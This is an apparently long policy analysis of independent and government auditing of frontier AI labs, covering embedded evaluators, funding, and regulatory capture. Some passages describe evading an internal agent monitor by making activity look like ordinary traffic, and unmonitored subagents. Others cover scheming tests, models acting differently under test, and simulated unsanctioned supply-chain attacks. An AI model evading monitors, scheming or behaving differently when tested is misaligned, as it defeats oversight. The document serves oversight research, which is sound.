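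Government would supervise this system. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation.

The strongest argument for public testing is that a government can give its testers legal powers, as the European Union has done, while a private evaluator has access to a company only as long as the company agrees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Those ties have not stopped METR from publishing awkward findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI,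 but the objection about authority does not depend on METR's honesty.

Public testers can also use secret intelligence and don't depend on fees from developers. However, they answer to politicians, and CAISI lost a director within days, apparently over his former employer. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing themselves. That wouldn't solve the problem, because a politicised agency could also pressure the auditors it accredits.

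Both camps want independent people to see confidential information, and both want government to help decide what counts as a good audit. Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to regulators in some cases, so their system also needs officials who can understand them. The camps disagree mainly over who should do the everyday testing. A sensible division would have governments run the tests that use secret knowledge of weapons or attackers, and have auditors do the slower work of checking whether a company does what it claims.

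### How an embedded assessment works

Tests just before launch miss what happens earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

A small trial at Anthropic supports this. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one setting on a computer made an agent's activity look like ordinary traffic, which the monitor ignored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left subagents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of its discovery. Even a tester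 with the fullest outside access to the model would probably have missed both flaws.

Charnock, who also led the study that defined the three access levels, wrote the paper with colleagues at the research institute GovAI and elsewhere. The paper sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle first. The table compares its recommendations with the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce. The pilot is a useful comparison because Transluce has published its terms in detail.

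| Question | GovAI paper's recommendation | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the model's alignment | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| How do they get information? | Systems, staff and documents, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, past transcripts, and selected tests and documents |
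| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When do assessments happen? | All the time, with special investigations after incidents or major changes | From early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| What are the terms? | Both sides agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
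| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | One report, with redactions of non-public information and no results on internal-only models |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board | A contact at OpenAI, then executives and the board's safety committee |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models makes this pilot much less valuable to the public. One of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company is to learn about models that nobody outside can test. OpenAI's board committee will get the complete report, so the findings may still lead to changes, but a government would have to ask for them. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It will report publicly which requests for more access OpenAI granted or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

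Continuous access is recommended because developers change their models, tools and monitoring so fast that an assessment accurate in March can be wrong by May. Other industries have accepted permanent inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and bank examiners keep a constant presence at the largest US banks. However, people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise one another. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, but each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. If too few people have the skills for rotation to work, colleagues based elsewhere could review the findings instead.

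If evaluators visit only when the developer invites them, the developer may choose times when it expects good results. Surprise visits would help, and food and drug inspectors already make them. But a developer needs time to arrange vetting, equipment and supervision, and may never voluntarily agree to surprise visits.

The paper is less firm about some incentives, such as an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before publication. It notes that this could persuade nervous companies to take part. But it would also let a company suppress an adverse report and still announce that it had undergone an independent review. The paper ultimately favours guarantees that developers cannot block publication, which seems right for any assessment a government intends to rely on.

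### Minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum set a lower bar in its open letter of 18 September 2026, which lists five conditions for a credible embedded evaluation:

- Evaluators are independent of the companies, control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after a time-limited redaction process.
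- Companies cannot punish them for unflattering results, and their funding continues if they report some.
- They get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The condition about funding matters because a promise of editorial control does little to protect a small group that would have to dismiss half its staff if a developer ended the arrangement. The letter also treats embedded work as an addition to public transparency and wider access for researchers. A government that accepted a few embedded teams in place of its own access would be going against the evaluators' advice.

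### What developers have agreed to and done

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

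Anthropic's arrangement appears more generous. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over its conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

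OpenAI first published a list of areas it wanted assessors to test, including its safety arguments and the strength of its safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

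These four have quite different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, but a government should not count it as an independent audit.

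Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of these projects whose size has been published. It involves six people for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, roughly twice the 48 that the illustrative government plan allowed for testing one model. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had far less time to notice that something was missing from the evidence.

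Critics say that OpenAI has delivered much less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could easily discourage an employee from reporting that a manager ignored a warning.

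Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having office rumours published, and an assessor can still use a rumour to decide which logs to request. But it gives the company a say in whether some of the best evidence about its own conduct is published.

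OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but fall well short of Altman's pledge. He still welcomes them, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite anyone. Both judgements seem fair. The Accord is worded more loosely than the pledge, which shows why a government that wants particular kinds of access should specify them in writing.

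### Testing a developer's claims

An assessor with six weeks and a large amount of information needs a way to choose what to examine. Apollo Research proposes organising the work around specific claims that a developer makes about safety. OpenAI has adopted similar language, defining a safety claim as an assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions and limits stated, and a safety case as a structured argument built from such claims.

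Apollo Research is most concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make before it continues, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers the same four subjects. Each claim needs different evidence, and the last column suggests a result that would count against it.

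| Claim | Where to look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer | Training tasks, rewards and records | A task that gave a higher reward for disabling a monitor |
| Strong tests find no tendency to do so | The developer's tests and the assessor's own | A realistic test in which the model tries it |
| The model never tried it while working inside the company | Logs of internal use | A single genuine attempt |
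| Someone would detect such reasoning | Raw chain of thought and monitoring systems | Planted examples that the monitors miss |

One counterexample can refute the third claim, but assessors will find it very hard to confirm. Suppose they read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal work and find no attempt at subversion. Dividing three by the sample size gives them 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. If the company's agents carried out ten million tasks, 0.1% would still be 10,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the assessors would recognise every attempt they saw. They therefore can't conclude "never" from a sample, but they can honestly report the upper limit.

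This design makes it harder for a developer to change its account after a bad result. But assessors may check only what the company has claimed. A list about scheming, for example, would not lead anyone to discover that a disgruntled employee could copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues therefore want embedded evaluators to be free to follow up unexpected findings, and to get more information unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing.

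### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor that depends on one client has reason to keep that client happy, even if nobody asks for a favour. The danger is greater when the client also chooses the auditor, because the client can look for one known to be lenient.

| Who pays | Who chooses | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested developer | Usually the developer | The money is available now | A critical evaluator may lose its client |
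| All developers, through a compulsory levy | A public or industry body | No single developer controls an evaluator's income | It needs a law, and large developers may demand influence over the spending |
| Taxpayers | The government | The evaluator needs no industry money | Budgets are small and politicians can cut them |
| Developers that opt in to a clearing house | The clearing house | A developer cannot pick its own auditor | A developer that expects bad news can stay out |

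Anthropic has taken the quickest route and will pay Accenture to embed evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each over five years to build capacity for this work. Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year between them, more than four times AISI's annual budget. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Anthropic concedes in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

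Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees. But it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it stands to gain commercially if they trust such products. If it does significant other business with Anthropic, the arrangement would not meet the first condition in the Evaluator Forum's letter, which was published on the same day as the announcement. Reports from SecureBio and METR could make a lenient Accenture report easier to spot, but they would not remove the conflict of interest.

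Some non-profits take no fee. Transluce, for example, is accepting only computing, equipment and desks from OpenAI for its pilot. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but the evaluator still depends on other funders, and the developer can still decide not to invite it back. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation. Such rules deal with personal conflicts better than with an evaluator's need for future work.

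A levy would spread the cost among developers. IFP's plan for CAISI, for example, would cost $84 million a year, or $14 million each if six developers shared it equally. That is a small sum for companies that can offer a single engineer more. If payment were voluntary and two of the six refused, the others would have to pay $21 million each or accept a smaller programme. A compulsory levy would avoid this and prevent a developer from reducing an evaluator's income because of a dispute.

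Under the Federation of American Scientists' clearing house plan, developers would pay for audits but not choose their auditors. The federal government would run or oversee a body that accredits auditors against minimum standards, collects an opt-in fee from the industry and assigns an auditor to each audit. An auditor that criticised one developer could still get its next assignment from the clearing house. Of the options in the table, this one best addresses the problem of auditors going easy on developers, provided there are enough auditors. If only three groups can audit a frontier developer and two have ties to it, the clearing house has only one independent auditor to assign. The opt-in fee is the weaker part of the plan, because developers have little reason to join unless customers, insurers or government buyers refuse to deal with those that stay out.

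### Research centres and the classified tests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a separate proposal for the hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it. Nobody outside the agency has both the authority and the technical knowledge to catch a mistake. A threshold set too high could let a dangerous model avoid the order's early-access arrangements, while one set too low would waste scarce testing time.

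The proposed remedy is to use federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that do long-term work for a government agency, as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. Candidates for this role include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity, already have secure buildings, and operate under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees.

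These centres would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the government. They would be appointed by the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War), which includes the NSA. A centre that criticised the design of the NSA's tests would therefore be criticising part of its own sponsor. Assessors from a civilian department's laboratories might find it easier to criticise the NSA, although they would need the same clearances.

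The Federation concedes that the extra step also takes time, but considers this manageable because the staff, contracts and facilities exist. If a centre needed one week to check each model's result and the government had the full 30 days, the agencies would have 23 days for their own tests. That is about 16 working days, fewer than the 20 considered appropriate under the EU's code. The centre could avoid most of the delay by checking the tests and the threshold before a model arrives and examining results while the agencies are still working, so that only a disputed case would need extra days at the end.

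### What American laws and proposals ask of auditors

State laws have moved further towards compulsory audits than the federal executive order, which leaves participation to the developer. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois' SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety provisions. Developers must also publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The arrangement has the usual weakness that the developer selects its own auditor. A compliance audit may also be largely a check that the company followed its published plan, even if the plan was poor.

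California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. An embedded evaluator's quarterly report could be a useful check on these assessments, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues chose that interval.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed law can protect companies more than the public. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have done little to change employers' behaviour because its scope is narrow. An audit law for frontier models could fail in the same way if it covered released products but not the models that companies use internally.

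Other American proposals would license "independent verification organisations" to certify that models meet particular requirements, or create a single independent or semi-independent body to test them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. A certificate could therefore give false comfort even if the auditor was competent and honest.

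Developers might also set up a self-regulatory body. It could start sooner than a public agency and draw on engineers who know the technology. But if its members chose its leaders and funded it, they could keep the standards at a level they already met. Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" could limit that risk, because the government would have the final decision on standards and the body could expel a bad auditor. Evaluators have made a modest start with the Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets terms for outside evaluations. It has some early adopters, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI.

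### What a government cannot hand over

A government can check the auditors it accredits by rerunning a sample of their tests. Suppose that 10% of an auditor's results are wrong and a rerun would expose any of them. If officials rerun 20 results chosen at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰). With five reruns, the chance is 41%. The officials must choose the sample themselves, without telling the auditor in advance which results they will rerun.

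Governments also need someone to receive evaluators' warnings. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take very serious problems to a public body if the developer's board fails to deal with them. The official who receives the warning needs a security clearance, enough technical knowledge to follow a largely unredacted report, and a way to act on it. AISI and CAISI would have to act through ministers or other agencies.

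Governments may also lose an outside evaluator if an AI company buys it. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the sale had gone through, any government that relied on Goodfire to examine OpenAI's models would have lost its independent evaluator. To continue testing, it would have needed its own copies of the tests, the right to keep using them, and at least a few people who knew how to run them.

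## How dependence on companies can bias a regulator

A public body can make every important decision itself and still favour the companies it oversees. Scholars call this regulatory capture, and have mostly studied it in industries much older than AI, where official inquiries have often established who knew what, and when.

### What counts as capture

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can do things that a company cannot do for itself, such as keep competitors out. Politicians supply the rules in return for votes and money. Stigler based this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, and states where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier trucks.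 In AI, the equivalent might be a licensing rule that only the largest developers could afford to meet.

Government testers are more likely to err by being too lenient. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call this corrosive capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They define capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They ask for more proof than Stigler did, because a critic has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry caused the move. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still do some good.

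That definition would miss some of what worries AISI's critics. If an official cuts an awkward sentence because a developer might take offence, the industry has done nothing, but the published report is as misleading as if the developer had asked for the cut. Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, is too broad. It covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention, so it would include a developer's honest warning that a test is broken. It would be more useful for an evaluator to ask whether it would have decided differently if the company had no power over it.

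*Law Proofing the Future* argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to people who know more than they do. That paper opposes a central government regulator, but its point also applies to public testers.

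There is little direct evidence about AI. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in 2024. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, nine their management of information, and seven deference to their status. These interviews are a good guide to what informed people worry about, but they do not show how often companies succeed in influencing regulators.

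### Five ways it can happen

| Mechanism | Causal steps | Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of information | The developer chooses what to supply. Evaluators build their tests around it and miss what lies outside. | The evaluator's findings keep matching the developer's own. | The developer's tests were sound. |
| Fear of losing access | The developer can withhold its next model. Staff expect criticism to cost them access, so they drop a test or soften a report. | Reports are milder or later for developers that can withhold models. | The evaluator is giving the developer time to fix a flaw before criminals read about it. |
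| Hope of later jobs | An official sees the developer as a likely employer and avoids annoying it. | Officials are gentler with companies that later hire them. | Companies hire the officials who know their products best. |
| Shared outlook | Evaluators and developers train, work and socialise together. They come to share assumptions, and nobody questions them. | Evaluators rarely test for harms that developers consider unimportant. | Both sides looked at the same evidence and were right. |
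| Funding | A company's money or equipment supports the work. The evaluator needs it again next year and avoids displeasing the company. | Priorities or findings change when the funder changes. | New money paid for tests that the evaluator already wanted to run. |

A company can also control information by supplying too much of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who uses the term "information capture" for burying an agency in more material than it has the resources to process. For example, a developer could answer every request in full by delivering 50,000 pages of test records four weeks before a launch, leaving the evaluators little chance of finding the important pages.

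A shared outlook is the hardest of these to prove, because it involves no threat or reward and a regulator biased in this way would sincerely deny it. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak argues that before the financial crisis, regulators adopted the views of people they identified with, looked up to or met often.

Signs that a regulator is biased toward a company can be ambiguous. The Star carried a New York Times story in which AISI's red team talked a model into giving a recipe for a lethal mixture. The newspaper agreed not to name the model "for safety reasons". Naming it could have led malicious users to the weakest product, but leaving the name out also spared the developer damaging publicity. Good security practice and a wish to please the company would both have led to the same decision, so it is not evidence of either.

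### Boeing and Volkswagen

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, faulty sensor data had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Roughly 1,500 employees had this role, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, cites an internal survey in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure.

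Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that the company had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. Some FAA flight test staff knew of the change, but important certification engineers did not. The House report adds that Boeing withheld the result of a simulator test in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

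A lack of information better explains the FAA's decision to certify the aircraft than its decision to let it keep flying after the first crash. After that crash, the agency's own analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA still allowed flights while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed three months later.

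Volkswagen used the product itself to control what regulators saw. Software in its diesel cars detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In a 2014 report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, they found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later counted about 482,000 affected cars in the United States.

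The Volkswagen case was fraud more than capture, at least in the United States. Regulators there relied on a test whose conditions the company knew in advance, but they were not lenient with it. They also needed legal power to get Volkswagen to admit what it had done. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, the company did so only when regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

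### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Good access does not help an agency that is unwilling to act on what it learns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors inside every nuclear power plant and can order a plant to shut down. In 2001 it wanted certain reactors inspected for cracks by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio asked for more time. NRC staff had drafted a shutdown order, but the agency agreed to wait until 16 February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel lining to hold back the pressure.

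The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to reduce the financial impact on the owner. The NRC's chairman disputed this. A regulator may properly consider the cost of a shutdown, especially if it thinks the risk is low, so the delay alone does not prove capture. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the NRC's own inspections had given it an incomplete picture of the plant. Inspectors had failed to follow up signs of corrosion, partly because the NRC regarded the plant as a good performer. The NRC seems more likely to have shared the owner's outlook than to have done the owner a favour.

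A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender, between 2004 and 2008. The agency took no formal enforcement action until 2008, the year the bank failed with about $300 billion in assets. Washington Mutual supplied between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue, and its director called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email.

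Funding probably mattered more in this case because banks could leave. A bank that changed its type of charter also changed its supervisor, and its fees went to the new one. Countrywide, another large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision this way in 2007. But money cannot explain everything that went wrong with bank supervision. The New York Federal Reserve did not depend on any one bank's fees, yet a review it commissioned from the finance professor David Beim in 2009 found examiners deferring to the banks they supervised. One person told Beim's team that they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

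### Fees for drug reviews

The case against industry funding is weaker at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their products, and these now fund about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1% to 3.5%.

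The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, but the FDA earns nothing extra by approving the drug, and a company cannot take its application to a rival American agency. The industry is more likely to influence the FDA through the deadlines attached to the fees, since the agency negotiates its performance goals with companies every five years. Carpenter and two medical researchers found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and FDA staff disputed the data.

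Carpenter also showed, in *Protection without Capture* (2004), why an honest agency might approve large companies' drugs sooner. Large companies apply often, so the agency knows more about them and needs less time to judge a new application. An outsider who saw only the approval times might conclude that these companies had bought favours. Likewise, AISI may finish a report on an OpenAI model quickly because it has already tested many OpenAI models.

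### People who change sides

Many officials in technical fields have worked for the industry they oversee, or will do so later. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of how to design AI regulation, notes that people qualified to work in an industry often have the skills and contacts that its regulator needs. The number of officials who move between the two is therefore very weak evidence of bias. Better evidence would be officials behaving differently before they move.

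Studies that measured behaviour have reached different conclusions. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) examined 336 lawyers who had worked on civil cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Overall, those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the commission had been tougher, possibly because employers want people who have shown they can win difficult cases. Some groups still showed signs of leniency. David Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that American bank regulators lost more staff to industry when enforcement was strict, and concluded that this did not fit well with the idea that regulators do favours in return for jobs.

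Patent examiners appear more biased. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The difference may depend on what an employer can learn from an official's record. A law firm benefits from a lawyer's reputation for toughness, whereas a firm that applies for patents has less use for an examiner who rejects them. AI developers could want either kind of official. A safety team would value a tester who had broken the company's own safeguards, while a government relations office might prefer someone who had avoided conflict.

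### What carries over to frontier AI

Because there are few developers, a public tester depends more on each one. CAISI has five announced partners, so if it fell out with one, it could lose a fifth of its arranged access, and perhaps the model it most needs to see. Unlike the FDA, AI testers also face the problem that a developer can cooperate with whichever of them it finds easiest to deal with, much as a bank could once choose its supervisor.

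Bias is also harder to detect when there are so few cases. Suppose an evaluator published nine of its ten critical reports on open-weight models but only five of its ten on closed models. An evaluator that treated both groups alike would still show a gap at least this large about one time in seven by chance, so the gap would be only weak evidence that the evaluator feared losing access.

The FDA had months to question a company's data, and bank examiners had years, but AISI may have a week. A team with less time has to accept more of what the developer tells it. But frequent releases also give evaluators more chances to correct a mistake, whereas an aircraft or a reactor may stay in service for decades.

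Like Volkswagen's cars, a frontier model can detect a test and behave differently, but possibly without anyone at the company having intended it or known about it. In that case, investigators would find no dishonest engineer or incriminating email. The West Virginia team found the Volkswagen discrepancy by driving cars on public roads. The closest equivalent for AI is to compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its real use, which the developer holds.

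Davis-Besse and Washington Mutual are poor guides to AISI and CAISI, because the regulators in those cases failed to use powers that the AI testers do not have. Companies have less to gain from capturing a weak evaluator, though being able to say "tested by the UK government" at a launch is still valuable. An AI tester's bias would show up in which harms it tested and how it worded its findings. The European AI Office does have enforcement powers, so the banking case is more relevant to it, especially if its preference for informal discussions becomes a habit.

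### Is AISI too close to developers?

AISI's critics generally praise its work but object to the terms of its access to models. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute believes AISI has world-class technical capacity but relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. Cavanaugh and Camilleri doubt that AISI can continue to count on its privileged access.

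AISI's budget, reputation and influence depend partly on early access to models. A manager choosing between two equally useful tests might therefore pick the one less likely to embarrass a developer, and nobody outside AISI would learn about the other. This is plausible because the investigators of the Hugging Face breach admitted that a similar worry had affected some of their drafting.

Defenders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) reply that cooperation has made models safer. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its tests benefited from tools and details of safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. The team had recently taken about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. Cavanaugh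 and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, makes the most favourable case. She argues that hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading labs helped AISI win companies' trust. She says AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. This overstates the danger, because getting past a filter is only one of many steps towards a weapon. She was a Google Public Policy Fellow when she wrote the piece, which is a reason to check her claims but not to dismiss them. OpenAI's account of the work supports her main point.

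Success stories are also limited as evidence because companies help decide which ones the public hears. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for company responses to a much larger set of 1,120 findings. These came from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no public record of the company responding with a specific and proportionate measure and attributing it to the finding.

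A company may fix a flaw quietly or without crediting the people who found it, so 86% is not the share of problems that companies ignored. The set also includes many reports by outsiders with no special relationship to the developer. If findings from close partnerships turned out to get a better response than the rest, that would support AISI's approach. For now, the GPT-5 example shows that working closely with a company can get flaws fixed, but the Belfer Center study shows that the public usually cannot confirm a fix.

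UK AISI has also published bad news about companies whose models it wants to test. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach victims through software they trust. AISI published this while its early access to OpenAI's new models was in doubt, which gave it a reason to wait. This report and AISI's report on its own test incident, which named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, are good evidence that AISI does not routinely suppress criticism. A milder bias is still possible, because nobody outside AISI can compare its published reports with its drafts or with the tests it decided against.

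### Influence and suspicion

The most discussed British conflict of interest in 2026 involved a different public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. Its chair, Matt Clifford, was a former adviser on AI to the prime minister. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he joined Anthropic in September to run its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA post. The chair of the Commons science committee objected in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), calling the two roles "a clear conflict of interest". Two days later, Clifford decided to resign.

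Clifford told officials about the job on 31 July and chaired a public funding body for more than a month before the public announcement on 2 September. In a letter to the committee, the science minister, McDonald (2026), explained that officials had assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August, including Clifford's withdrawal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Officials considered the arrangement manageable, but Parliament disagreed. No published evidence shows that Clifford did anything for Anthropic before the announcement.

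AISI's senior staff have mostly moved the other way, from developers into government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, would give up her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September, for personal reasons. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Her career doesn't support the idea that AISI's leaders are waiting for jobs at developers, though one case proves little. She might still have picked up some of OpenAI's outlook while working there.

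A shared outlook does not always favour companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many people in it worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Evaluators who share that worry might examine the wrong harms. They might also overestimate the danger, which developers would probably not want.

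The main pressure on CAISI seems to come from the White House, to which its staff now report informally, according to PBS's *AP sources* (2026). An AI company that wanted a softer assessment might therefore do better to lobby the president's advisers than the testers. CAISI's staff would then receive a political instruction and might never know that a company was behind it. This is plausible, but nobody has documented a case. Some decisions that favour American companies may simply follow from CAISI's official duties.

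| Mechanism | Documented at or near AISI and CAISI | Inferred, without a known case |
|---|---|---|
| Control of information | Developers choose much of what testers learn about models and safeguards. | They have steered testers away from a serious flaw. |
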